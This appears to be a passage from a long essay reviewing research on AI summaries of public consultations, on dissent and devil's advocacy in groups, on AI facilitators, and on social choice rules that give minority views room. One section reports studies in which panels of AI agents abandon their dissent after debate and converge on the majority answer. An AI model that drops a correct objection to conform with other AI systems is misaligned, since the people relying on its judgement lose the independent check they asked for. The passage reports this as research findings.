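The most detailed evidence comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the study which found that people who feel outnumbered and people who write unusual things are mostly different people. Its authors built a dataset called DeliberationBank. They asked 3,000 Americans, 300 for each of ten questions, to write an opinion. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how to improve tipping. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries from batches of these opinions. Finally, 4,500 other people each wrote an opinion of their own and rated one summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

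- Representativeness: how far does the summary reflect the rater's own perspective?
- Informativeness: how much useful information does it give?
- Neutrality: is it balanced and unbiased?
- Policy approval: would the rater be happy for policymakers to use it when making decisions?

The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, which predicts how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. This let them test 18 language models without recruiting thousands more people. GPT-5-mini had the highest average score across the four dimensions, 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the smallest model had the lowest, 0.55.

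Scores rose as the number of opinions in a batch grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off, so the models made little use of the extra opinions in larger batches. The order of the opinions made no clear difference. In the paper's test of two models, with up to 1,000 comments at a time, those near the top of the list did no better than those further down, although the paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings.

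### The gap between minority and other opinions

The researchers compared how well the summaries represented minority opinions and all the others. They used both of their definitions of a minority, people's own report and the local outlier factor. As a control, they also picked opinions at random.

| Minority | Question | Gap in representativeness (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| People's own report | Tariffs | up to 0.08, depending on the model |
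| People's own report | How AI has changed your life | about 0.02 |
| Outlier detection | Tariffs | 0.03 |
| Outlier detection | How AI has changed your life | 0.04 |
| Outlier detection | All ten questions | 0.036 |
| Random choice | All ten questions | 0.001 |

Minority opinions scored lower under both definitions, and the control shows that comparing a small group with a large one does not by itself produce this result. But the gaps are modest. One point on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 here, so the largest gap is about two thirds of a point and the ten-question average is less than a third. That average could still include a few serious losses. If one minority opinion in ten lost three points because the summary ignored it, and the other nine lost nothing, the average gap would be about the same.

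The researchers think the gap was widest on tariffs because few people felt they were in a minority on that topic, which made those few people's views easier to overlook. The type of question may also matter, since opposing views on tariffs contradict each other, while different accounts of how AI has changed people's lives can all be true.

Better models did not close the gap, which ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across the 18 models over the ten questions, although those models are now old. Different instructions might narrow it more. The researchers asked for "an overall summary of the comments" and did not mention minority views, so the study measures what models do by default. The study also did not include summaries by human analysts, who may leave out just as much.

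### Whether the judge is reliable

These gaps are DeliberationJudge's predictions. Nobody whose opinion went into a summary read it and said whether it represented them, so the results depend on how accurate the judge is.

DeliberationJudge adapts DeBERTa, a small language model from 2020. It takes the question, one person's opinion and a summary, and gives a score for each of the four dimensions. The researchers trained it on judgements from 3,600 people and tested it on those from the other 900. Its scores had a Spearman's correlation of about 0.48 with people's judgements, where 1 means that both put everything in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general models tested as judges, reached about 0.20.

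The general models had to predict how unfamiliar raters would use a five-point scale, given only the raters' guidelines. Adding examples helped somewhat. Given five sample ratings, GPT-5 scored 0.37 on representativeness, not far below DeliberationJudge's 0.47, but only 0.13 on informativeness. So general models may be reasonably good at judging whether a summary covers an opinion, but worse at predicting what people find informative.

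DeliberationJudge also had an advantage in the test because its training data probably included most of the test summaries. Six people had rated each summary, and the researchers divided the ratings at random between training and testing. When they tried it on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, its correlation for representativeness fell to 0.20, so a council could not rely on it to check a report about the high street.

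The judge's errors could make the measured gap too small or too large. A weak predictor tends to give everyone a score near the average, which would understate the gap. But DeliberationJudge was trained on few unusual opinions and might fail to detect when a summary covers one in different words, which would overstate it. The direction of the result is fairly convincing because it holds under two definitions that pick out different people, but its size is much less certain.

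### Checks on real consultations

British officials have checked more directly what an AI tool missed. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the government's Consult tool during a live consultation on cosmetic procedures. The consultation received 2,075 responses from individuals and 132 from organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. For each question, Consult proposed a list of themes, which officials edited. A language model then assigned every answer to one or more themes, and six officials checked its work answer by answer.

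The officials left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. Its average F1 score was 0.76. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one. Two human reviewers in an earlier evaluation scored 0.81 against each other, so Consult came close to human consistency. But the officials saw Consult's answer before giving their own, which probably made them agree with it more often.

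F1 also gives little information about outliers. If a resident gives three reasons and the tool finds two, the response scores 0.8, whether the missing reason was the most popular in the country or one that nobody else had thought of. The evaluation stresses that the officials' corrections hardly changed the ranking of themes. That is useful to a minister who wants to know the main concerns, but a view with one supporter would be at the bottom of the ranking with or without the corrections.

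When correcting Consult's labels, officials added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so the tool omitted themes more often than it wrongly added them. Both the officials and Consult could use the label "Other" for a reason that was not on the list, but the officials used it 793 times and Consult 47 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed the label "No Reason Given", because they had found a reason where Consult had recorded none. This could easily happen to the front-door message if the list of themes covered only trade, safety and air quality.

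Officials added the label "Other" to 14% of responses, but fewer than that contained a view missing from the list of themes. They also used the label for general negative comments, and sometimes when they had overlooked a theme that was on the list.

The Independent Water Commission's review of water regulation in England and Wales was a much larger exercise with a lighter check. It received over 50,000 responses in the spring of 2025. Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to National Technology News' *Government reveals AI sped up decision to axe Ofwat*. The Commission's *interim summary of responses* reports a high level of agreement between the tool and human reviewers on a sample. If the experts spent all 22 hours reading responses, at the Scottish officials' median of 23 seconds each, they would have read about 3,400,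 or 7%, and would probably have missed a reason that only one person gave.

### Why views drop out

AI summaries may leave out minority views because fewer people express them. A model that summarizes what comments have in common will pick up popular opinions first. To test this explanation, researchers would have to change how many people hold a view while keeping its wording the same. DeliberationBank does not do this, and its minorities differed in wording as well as number. People who felt outnumbered often wrote hesitantly, with phrases like "I'm not sure", which may have made their opinions easier to overlook.

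Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tested the related idea that models leave out disagreement when they have to weigh opinions and write at the same time. They used film reviews because critics contradicted one another about some aspect of roughly 40% of the films. In their method, one model records whether each critic liked or disliked seven aspects of the film, such as the plot and the pacing. A formula then finds the overall verdict that conflicts least with the critics' views, and a language model only has to put it into words. The method worked consistently across models. When the models did the weighing themselves, a few strong ones, including GPT-5, did about as well, but others did much worse.

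This method makes summaries of divided opinion more dependable, but it would not preserve a lone dissenting view. If the formula simply adds up the conflicts, nine critics who liked the plot will outweigh one who hated it. The method also has no category for objections that fall outside the seven aspects.

That second problem affects any system that sorts opinions into categories. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models sort 1,260 public comments on an American rule about which foods shops must stock to accept federal food benefits. The models were 93–96% accurate on whether a comment supported the rule. But when they could name the main argument freely, all four chose the same theme for only 1.4% of comments. When they had to choose from 17 categories drawn up by experts, they agreed on 30%. Each model had used between 137 and 237 themes without the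 list but used only 15 or 16 with it, so much of the disagreement disappeared because the models had fewer ways to express it.

A convenience-store worker commented that having to keep a set number of items on display would leave perishable food to spoil. One model filed this comment under wasted stock, and the other three filed it under the burden or impact on small businesses. An official who saw only the second kind of label would not learn about the concern about spoiled food. Najera and colleagues show how sorting comments can hide a minority view, but they did not count how often this happened.

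The evidence about length is more direct. When the Scottish officials went back to the answers they had marked "Other", they found that Consult's original, longer list of themes had included most of the missing reasons. The reasons were lost when the tool condensed the list and the officials edited it. Some of the officials thought afterwards that they should have trusted the first list more. An easy precaution would be to keep the long list and search it for rare themes before publishing the short one.

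The last possible cause is training or selection that rewards broad approval, because a text that most people like may leave little room for a view they reject. But the Habermas Machine selects statements for predicted approval, and Tessler and colleagues found that it gave minorities at least their proportional weight. Nobody has settled whether the usual training on human ratings makes language models' summaries worse for minorities. That would require comparing the same model's summaries before and after the training.

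### What survives repeated rounds

Some systems revise their summaries several times, which could either restore a missing view or gradually remove it. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, simulated this process with AI agents standing in for Swiss members of parliament. Each agent's positions came from one member's votes, speeches and documents. Within each party, a mediating model drafted statements on a proposal, the agents said what was missing or distorted, and the model revised the statements, for five rounds. The study divided each party into factions by voting record. It counted a faction as covered if its agents rated the statement at least 3.75 out of 5 on average, and it gave every faction equal weight regardless of size.

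After five rounds, the statements covered clearly more factions than the party's own press release in 47 of 62 comparisons, despite a limit of 200 tokens (about 150 words). A short text can therefore include several points of view. The statements had this advantage less often for two conservative parties, the Swiss People's Party (7 of 11) and the Evangelical People's Party (3 of 7).

Press releases are a weak baseline because parties write them to look united. The ratings also came from agents standing in for politicians, and some were better stand-ins than others. The study compared the agents' ratings of press releases with ratings based on what the same politicians had said in parliament. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party. Gudiño-Rosero also warns that a statement can satisfy a minority faction by blending its concerns into a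 single voice, which hides the disagreement from voters.

Dissent is much more likely to disappear when AI agents can change their minds. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), panels of seven AI judges assessed proposed answers to problems. They were unanimous 39.5% of the time before seeing one another's opinions, 95.2% after one round of debate, and 99.3% after two more. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) looked at groups of three agents that started out split two to one. When these groups became unanimous, they usually chose the original majority's answer.

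The Swiss agents could not give way like this, because the study fixed their positions at the start and only the statement could change. This is a good reason for a facilitator to keep each member's original words and check every new draft against them, instead of working from the previous draft.

If organisers use several models to check a summary and let them confer, a model that identified a missing objection may drop the point within a round. This doesn't always happen. When Najera and colleagues showed models one another's labels for 40 comments, without a debate, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each kept its own reading of 31. A human reader who saw the models' labels changed 21, and nine of those changes introduced an idea that none of the models had suggested. Organisers would catch more by keeping the models' first answers and having a person read the comments the models disagree on than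 by asking the models to agree.

### Training models to cover more viewpoints

Developers can also reward a model for breadth. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to answer with several perspectives at once. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable at a given time. For each situation in the training data, the researchers had a reference list of perspectives, which a machine had written and people had reviewed. The model wrote its own list, and a program paired up perspectives that meant nearly the same thing, using each one only once. The model's reward was roughly:

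$$R=a\cdot\frac{\text{reference perspectives matched}}{\text{all reference perspectives}}+b\cdot\frac{\text{distinct perspectives written}}{\text{all perspectives written}}+\text{a small bonus for format}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ set how much each part counts. The second part stops the model from repeating one idea in different words. After training, a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) scored 47 out of 100 on average for covering the reference perspectives, up from 17. Asking the untrained model for several perspectives raised its score to 27. The trained model covered longer lists less well, scoring 55 when the list had five perspectives and 42 when it had ten.

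These models generated perspectives on a situation rather than summarising what a real group had said, and the reward would need changing to train them to summarise. The formula does not penalise a distinct perspective that nobody holds, so a facilitator trained this way might keep the front-door objection and add four more that no member had made. The reference lists are also meant to contain socially acceptable views, which could exclude some outliers from the start.

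Perspectives that a model makes up may also lack what real people contribute. *DOCKET* (2026) compared language models' comments on proposed American regulations with the public's. About 60% of the models' points concerned procedure, compared with 16% of the public's. Only 0.8% of the models' points drew on experience, so a remark like the store worker's about spoiled food would be rare among them.

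Training for summaries could use the members' own contributions as the reference list and lower the reward whenever the summary included a view that matched none of them. A panel of twelve doesn't need to wait for such training, because its facilitator can compare the draft with each contribution. If one seems to be missing, the facilitator can ask the member who made it whether the draft has left something out.

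## Whether dissent voiced by a machine changes how a group thinks

A report can include the front-door objection and still achieve nothing if the eight read it, decide it is silly and carry on as before. The case for steelmanning depends on good objections making people think harder. Psychologists have long studied whether a colleague's objection has this effect, and whether a staged objection works as well as a sincere one. Experiments with objections raised by machines are much more recent.

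### Real and staged dissent between people

The devil's advocate began as an office of the Catholic Church, which from 1587 had someone argue against each candidate for sainthood. The Church dropped the traditional role in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud and believed it, to argue against her. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). The Church set Hitchens's argument aside as irrelevant, but she suspects that it examined the evidence more carefully because of him.

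Nemeth's own evidence comes from two experiments published in 2001. In the first, four people sat at a table behind partitions and typed messages about how much money an accident victim should get for pain and suffering. Every participant favoured less than $150,000, on a scale that went above $525,000. Each participant read messages that seemed to come from the other three, but the researchers had written them in advance. Two of these supposed colleagues always agreed with the participant, and the third either agreed too or argued for a high award. The dissenter's arguments were always the same, but some participants believed they were an honest opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

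Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers noted whether each thought was the participant's own or a paraphrase of someone else's, and which side it favoured. People who faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position, and Nemeth concludes that they were convincing themselves they had been right all along. Because she compares them with people who faced sincere dissent, the result shows that role-play unsettled people less, but not that it left them more entrenched than if nobody had objected.

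The obvious remedy is to tell the group what the devil's advocate really thinks. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tried this with groups of four that discussed a management problem for eight rounds. The dissenter was an accomplice typing from a fixed script. In one version, the dissenter simply disagreed. In the other three, the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and the group either did not know the advocate's real opinion, knew that it matched the majority's, or knew that it matched the script. Afterwards, participants suggested as many solutions as they could.

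Only the dissenter who had not been given a role led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. None of the three devil's advocates did better than the others, which is surprising because one was known to believe what they were arguing. The group read the same arguments from someone with the same opinion, yet asking that person to play a part was enough to remove the benefit.

Nemeth offers several explanations. A person who disagrees unprompted shows some courage, which suggests that the issue matters to them. Listeners also treat someone playing a role differently, since there is no point in trying to change that person's mind. *Making better decisions in groups*, a 2017 review, adds that people may argue less confidently for a position they have merely adopted. That probably happens in real meetings, but it can't explain Nemeth's results, because her dissenters all used the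 same script.

These experiments measured what individuals thought after reading prepared messages, not whether groups made better decisions. In 2002, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied something closer to an ordinary meeting, with 201 managers and employees in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the start and others were split two to one, and some of each used a devil's advocate. Groups that agree tend to look for information that supports their existing preference. Real disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did.

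Genuine disagreement and devil's advocacy can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied what stops people from putting more and more into a losing choice. They asked groups of three to divide money between two options over a series of decisions. Groups escalated their investment in a losing option less when their members had disagreed beforehand and one of them also played devil's advocate.

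A devil's advocate may still be much better than none. Roberto (2012) describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues gave groups a mystery to solve. Groups with an assigned devil's advocate did much better than groups without one. Reviews from the 1990s also concluded that such techniques improve group decisions, although this may be because the techniques give the discussion more structure. These results contradict Nemeth's less than they seem to, because she measured the balance of people's thoughts and the number of their ideas, whereas Roberto's groups had to put clues together to find one correct answer.

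### Hidden profiles

Roberto's mystery was a hidden profile, a task in which the members of a group can find the best option only by pooling their information. Groups are bad at these tasks. In the 1985 study by Garold Stasser and William Titus that introduced them, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, compared with 18% when some of it was divided among them.

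Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, used such a task to find out what disagreement contributes. Groups of three students chose a pilot for an airline from four candidates, each with ten good or bad points. Candidate C was the best, but the researchers distributed the facts so that C looked mediocre to each member:

| Information | Candidates A, B and D (each) | Candidate C |
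|---|---|---|
| Known to all three members | 4 good points | 1 good point, 3 bad |
| Known to only one member | 6 bad points, two per member | 6 good points, two per member |
| What each member sees | 4 good, 2 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
| Everything put together | 4 good, 6 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |

Two habits make it harder for discussion to solve the problem. Members often compare preferences and settle on one without going through the facts. When they do discuss facts, they mostly bring up and repeat the ones that everyone already knows or that support their own choice. The case for C depends on facts that not everyone knows and that don't support the members' own choices.

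The researchers asked the students for their preferences first and then formed groups with different mixtures of opinion:

| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

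Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for unanimous groups. One unanimous group named its favourite and finished without mentioning any facts. One dissenter against two helped as much as a three-way split.

The members who preferred C had no better information than anyone else and had presumably given some points more weight. They helped mainly by keeping the group talking about C until the others shared what they knew. Something similar could happen in the high street case. The objector may be wrong about what the council is entitled to do, but one of the eight might respond by mentioning that the council tried a closure years ago and dropped it.

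The benefit of disagreement among people who were all wrong is less certain than the benefit of having someone who prefers the right answer. It only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.044), and Stasser and Titus found no such benefit in 1985, although few of their groups had the intended mixture of opinions. The researchers in the later study also couldn't choose at random which students would prefer C, so those students may have differed from the rest in other ways.

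### Machines in hidden-profile tasks

A language model has no private facts about the candidates, but it can try to get people to share theirs. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) tested this on 1,475 people in 281 groups that had to choose a city for a sporting event. Each group had either GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) as its facilitator, a human facilitator, a single message asking members to share information, or no help. Groups with the AI shared more, mainly because their least active members became more involved. But neither the AI nor the human facilitator significantly affected which city groups chose, so more sharing is evidently not enough if the decisive facts still don't come out.

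Córdova and colleagues' system, which could also play devil's advocate, affected what people shared too. Members revealed significantly more about the best candidate when it posted to the whole group, and they repeated widely known facts less often when it wrote to them privately. Groups with the system also sent more messages signalling agreement on a choice, so a machine that raises objections need not keep a group from agreeing.

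Language models have practical advantages as dissenters. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people assigned to argue against their colleagues often produce superficial arguments for views they don't hold, and find it hard to be the antagonist all the time. A model can argue either side well without risking friendships. The same paper summarises an earlier experiment in which an AI devil's advocate challenged groups that were predicting risks. The groups examined the information more carefully and, under the right conditions, made better decisions.

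### Counterarguments and relayed messages

Hidden-profile groups usually consist of equals, but in the 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues, each group had one junior and three seniors. The participants, all Korean, chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire in 20-minute online chats. Every group did one task without AI and the other with it.

In half the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the majority's view after every eight messages. It usually acknowledged the majority's view, then asked a question. In the other half, it also relayed the junior's private messages in its own words. Everyone knew an AI was taking part, but only the junior knew about the private channel.

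The juniors rated their experience from 1 to 7. The averages show how differently the two designs affected them:

| Juniors' experience | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

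The researchers then used a regression that allowed for differences between individuals and gave less weight to extreme scores. They estimated that relaying messages lowered juniors' sense of safety by 1.40 points (standard error 0.28), which is unlikely to be due to chance. Counterarguments alone left juniors' sense of safety unchanged and raised their satisfaction with the decision by 1.17 points, whereas relaying lowered their satisfaction by 0.63. The seniors felt safe under every condition.

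The evidence is weak for Lee and colleagues' conclusion that relaying increased the juniors' participation. Juniors with the private channel sent no more messages than they did without AI. They typed about 23% more characters, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

In interviews, participants said safety fell because the seniors often ignored the AI. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. This hurt nobody when the AI had generated the objection itself, but juniors who had sent it their own opinion watched their colleagues dismiss that opinion. One had expected the opinion to get more recognition if it came from the AI, "but that was not the case, so I was a little intimidated".

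The relay had other drawbacks. Juniors had to follow the discussion while deciding what to tell the AI, then wait for its next turn, when the discussion might have moved on. One junior thought the AI's rewording was too formal. Another wondered who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision.

People liked the counterarguments partly because they made disagreement seem normal. With the AI disagreeing too, one participant "felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out". This helps someone who is afraid to speak, but it's different from getting the majority to reconsider. The seniors still usually got their way, and the researchers did not measure whether the seniors had considered both sides. Some seniors noticed that the AI changed its position as the group's opinion shifted, which made it look contrary rather than convinced. Nemeth thinks a dissenter has to be persistent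 to make others doubt themselves.

Each of the two AI conditions had only 12 juniors, so a few unhappy people could have moved the averages a good deal. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same team, reported that counterarguments raised satisfaction among 48 people in 12 groups without significantly changing how safe they felt. This is probably not a separate confirmation, because the juniors' safety ratings with the AI have exactly the same mean and spread as those in the 2026 paper, which suggests that both papers describe the same 12 groups.

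The researchers suggest requiring each member to reply to a counterargument before the group votes, and letting anyone who uses a relay edit and approve the wording and choose when it appears. These are sensible responses to the interviews, but the team has not tested them. If replies are required, senior members could each write a polite sentence without thinking any further about the counterargument.

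### Adding missing arguments

If people ignore a machine because it is a machine, hiding that fact should make it more effective. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether health services should use AI. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, a bot called Alex picked an argument from the list that nobody had mentioned and asked whether the group had considered it.

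Some groups saw Alex as an ordinary participant and others as a moderator. In the second experiment, some saw the label "AI Participant" or "AI Moderator". The researchers then removed the bot's messages and counted how many different arguments from the list the members themselves had made:

| Groups | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Participant | 16.2 | 16.2 |
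| Moderator | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| AI participant | – | 16.4 |
| AI moderator | – | 16.6 |

Compared with groups that had no bot, the moderator added 2.0 arguments without the AI label and 1.2 with it. This difference was not statistically significant, which is good news for organisers who want to be honest about their systems, but the label may have reduced the moderator's effect by too little for the experiment to detect.

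These numbers also don't show how much of the thinking was new. The bot supplied three arguments in each discussion, so members could have produced the whole increase by repeating some of them. But at least one group went beyond the bot's arguments. After the bot mentioned that AI can spot rare symptoms, members were soon discussing whether nurses would lose their jobs.

Alex chose missing arguments at random, whether or not they supported the majority, so it was not really a dissenter. Its list contained expert and mainstream ideas but no fringe opinions. This may help explain why, in the second experiment, participants thought the discussion represented different perspectives less well when the bot moderated, whether or not it was labelled. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation. Participants also felt they had less opportunity to contribute, although the balance of participation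 did not change. Vuk and colleagues suggest that some people saw the bot's arguments as interruptions that had little to do with the discussion.

*Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues, describes a system in the Netherlands designed to reduce group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to one another. This happens partly because members hear mostly arguments for their own side, and partly because they adjust their opinions to fit in. The researchers used a survey of over 12,000 Dutch people to build personas with different opinions on climate policy. After each round of discussion, an AI presented the persona whose outlook was most clearly missing from the discussion and argued from its point of view, using evidence from a collection of documents.

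Four groups of four master's students discussed compulsory home energy improvements, such as insulation, and offshore wind farms in separate sessions. Each group used the persona system for one topic and a consensus-seeking AI for the other. Fewer students moved further in the direction their group already leaned with the personas than with the consensus-seeking AI. Two of the four groups became more extreme on average with the consensus-seeking AI.

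Sixteen students are too few for firm conclusions, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The study also had no groups without AI, so the personas may have reduced polarisation or the other system increased it. Like other AI personas, these are not reliable guides to what real people think, although a survey is a better basis for them than a model's guesses.

The students' own ratings are more suggestive. They rated the personas 5.17 for bringing in new and persuasive arguments, and the consensus-seeking AI 3.98. The gap was smaller for making it easier to go against the dominant view, at 4.50 to 3.86. Ratings of respect and empathy for other opinions were about the same for both. Xia and colleagues think a persona may have less social influence because it lacks the presence of an actual group member.

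### Whether insincerity matters in a machine

None of these experiments compared a sincere dissenter, a human devil's advocate and a machine making the same argument, so we can only infer whether the penalty Nemeth found applies to machines.

Findings about human devil's advocates may not fully apply to machines. A human devil's advocate leaves listeners wondering what he or she really thinks, and they may resent the performance. People who know that a machine has no opinion don't have to guess at one, so they might judge its argument more calmly. The small effect of the AI label in the experiments by Vuk and colleagues fits this.

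But Nemeth's second experiment gives a reason for pessimism. Her devil's advocate failed even when everyone knew the advocate believed the argument, perhaps because someone had asked for the objection. An AI that objects after every eight messages does so because someone programmed it to, and everyone in the group can tell. They can't change its mind in any way that matters, because it has no vote. The seniors who ignored the AI behaved much as Nemeth would have predicted.

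These findings can all be right, because dissent affects a group in more than one way. It adds arguments and draws out facts, and an openly artificial system can apparently do this too. Dissent can also make people doubt themselves when someone they take seriously disagrees, but there is little sign that a machine has this effect. On the high street, an AI's version of the front-door objection would probably get the eight to discuss whether a vote can settle the matter, but it would be less likely to trouble them than the same objection from a neighbour across the table who won't give way.

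Newer models may narrow the gap. Lee and colleagues used a model from 2024, and a current one could hold to a position throughout a discussion, which would remove one of the seniors' complaints. But it would still be a machine, and people might take its arguments more seriously as they get used to good advice from AI, or ignore them as they do any regular reminder. A single session of 10 to 20 minutes can't show which, so a better test would follow a committee that meets every month for a year.

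The participants in these experiments were mostly students or people recruited online, who would not have to live with the decision or with one another. Neighbours on a residents' panel might listen more politely to a dissenter, or hold the dissent against them for years. Many of the tasks also had a correct answer that the right fact could reveal, whereas no fact will settle what a majority may fairly take from the minority. The dissenters mostly held ordinary opinions, such as preferring another candidate or a larger payment, and people may react quite differently to an argument that strikes them as odd.

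### Whether it matters that a member holds the view

A facilitator that makes the strongest case for an outlier view differs from most of the machines in these experiments because a real member of the group holds the view. It could tell the panel, "One of you thinks the council has no right to close the road, and this is the strongest case for that." None of these experiments tested such a message. The relay that Lee and colleagues built came closest, but it hid that a person was behind the argument. The juniors' opinions also came from an instruction sheet, so the group had no dissenter in Nemeth's sense.

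There is reason to expect that saying so would help. The eight could no longer dismiss the argument as something a program had generated, and they could question the person who holds it. In the airline experiment, groups did best when a member favoured the right candidate and kept returning to the subject, and someone who believes an argument is more likely to do that. This gives some experimental support to Mill's demand that people hear arguments from those who believe them. The drawback is that a panel of twelve may quickly work out who the objector is.

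How the facilitator introduces the argument could matter as much. If it announces that the panel will now consider the best case against its plan, the objector may seem to be playing a part, and Nemeth's results suggest that people lose influence this way even when the group knows they believe what they are arguing. It would be safer for the objector to speak first, unprompted, and for the AI to add to the argument afterwards if the objector agrees.

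If nobody in a group dissents, the members can argue against their own decision. Nemeth told Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, how the investment firm Finchwood Capital does this. Once the firm has decided to buy a stock, someone spends several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then has to answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close to real dissent as a group can get without a dissenter, because people who seriously argue against their own decision start to see its disadvantages.

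An AI could write such a memo in seconds, but then nobody in the firm would have done the thinking. To get the eight to take the front-door objection seriously, an AI facilitator might do better to ask each of them to write the best case for it before showing them its own version.

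## How much room a minority view is owed

Asking each of the eight to write the best case for the front-door objection would take much of the panel's afternoon for the sake of one member. The three who worry about trade might reasonably ask why nobody is doing the same for them. One answer is to give each view room in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Social choice theory, the mathematics of turning individual preferences into group decisions, has two precise versions of this idea. A group can publish several statements and guarantee one to every large enough minority, or it can publish a single statement and let minorities block the candidate statements they like least.

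### A place on the slate

A slate is a short list of statements that together represent a group. If the high-street report may contain four statements and the group has 12 members, each statement would ideally represent three people. Theorists who study committee elections have a test for this called justified representation, which *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) applies to opinions. Let $n$ be the number of members and $k$ the number of statements on the slate. If at least $n/k$ members all approve of the same statement, whether or not it is on the slate, then at least one of them must approve of a statement that is on the slate.

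Here $n/k$ is 3. The three who worry about trade would all approve of a statement that shoppers will go elsewhere, so the slate must contain something that at least one of them approves of. The lone objector has no such guarantee, because a group of one is too small. The slate would need 12 statements, one for each person on the panel, to extend the guarantee to a single member.

The test doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which groups matter. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) points out that it needs no demographic labels, because groups form around whatever people approve of. But the test is weak, because one statement in favour of the closure and one about trade would satisfy it, and the facilitator could fill the other two places with anything.

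A stricter version comes from Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, who call it balanced justified representation. The facilitator has to match every member to one statement, with the same number of members for each statement, give or take one. Members rate how well a statement captures their whole view. The slate fails if there is a group $S$, a statement $a$ and a rating $t$ such that

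$$|S|\ge \frac{n}{k}\quad\text{and}\quad u_i(a)\ge t>u_i(\text{statement matched to } i)\ \text{ for every } i \text{ in } S$$

where $u_i$ is member $i$'s rating. In other words, no group large enough to deserve a statement should be able to name one that they would all rate at $t$ or higher when all of them have to make do with something they rate lower.

On the high street, six of the eight supporters account for two of the four statements, and the three people who worry about trade account for a third. The other two supporters and the objector share the fourth. It could be another argument for the closure. The objector would reject that statement, but the rule protects only groups of at least three. It could also be the front-door objection, because only two supporters would then have a statement they dislike. The rule therefore allows the organiser to include the objection but does not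 require it.

Fish and colleagues use a language model to write new statements and to predict how each person would rate any statement. Each round of their process searches for the statement whose lowest rating within some group of $n/k$ people is as high as possible. It adds that statement to the slate, sets those people aside and repeats the search with the rest.

If three panellists would all rate some statement at 5, at least one of them ends up with a statement they rate at 5 or higher. When the process sets aside the first of the three, all three are still available, so it could pick their shared statement. The statement it picks must therefore score at least as well, which means the first person gets at least a 5.

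The proof assumes that the model predicts perfectly, but when the researchers tested GPT-4o, its predictions differed from real ratings by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. The process would also treat the objector oddly, because the last round would produce whatever the objector and two supporters of the closure could best agree on, although these three have nothing in common except that earlier rounds did not pick them.

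### A hundred opinions in five statements

For a later version of the paper, the researchers tried the process on abortion policy in August 2024. They asked 100 Americans to explain their views at length, and GPT-4o reduced the answers to five statements. Three clearly favoured legal abortion and one opposed abortion, possibly with exceptions. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported making it legal in cases of special hardship.

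A new sample of 100 people then rated how well each statement captured their own view. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of the seven ratings. Only one person rated theirs below "well".

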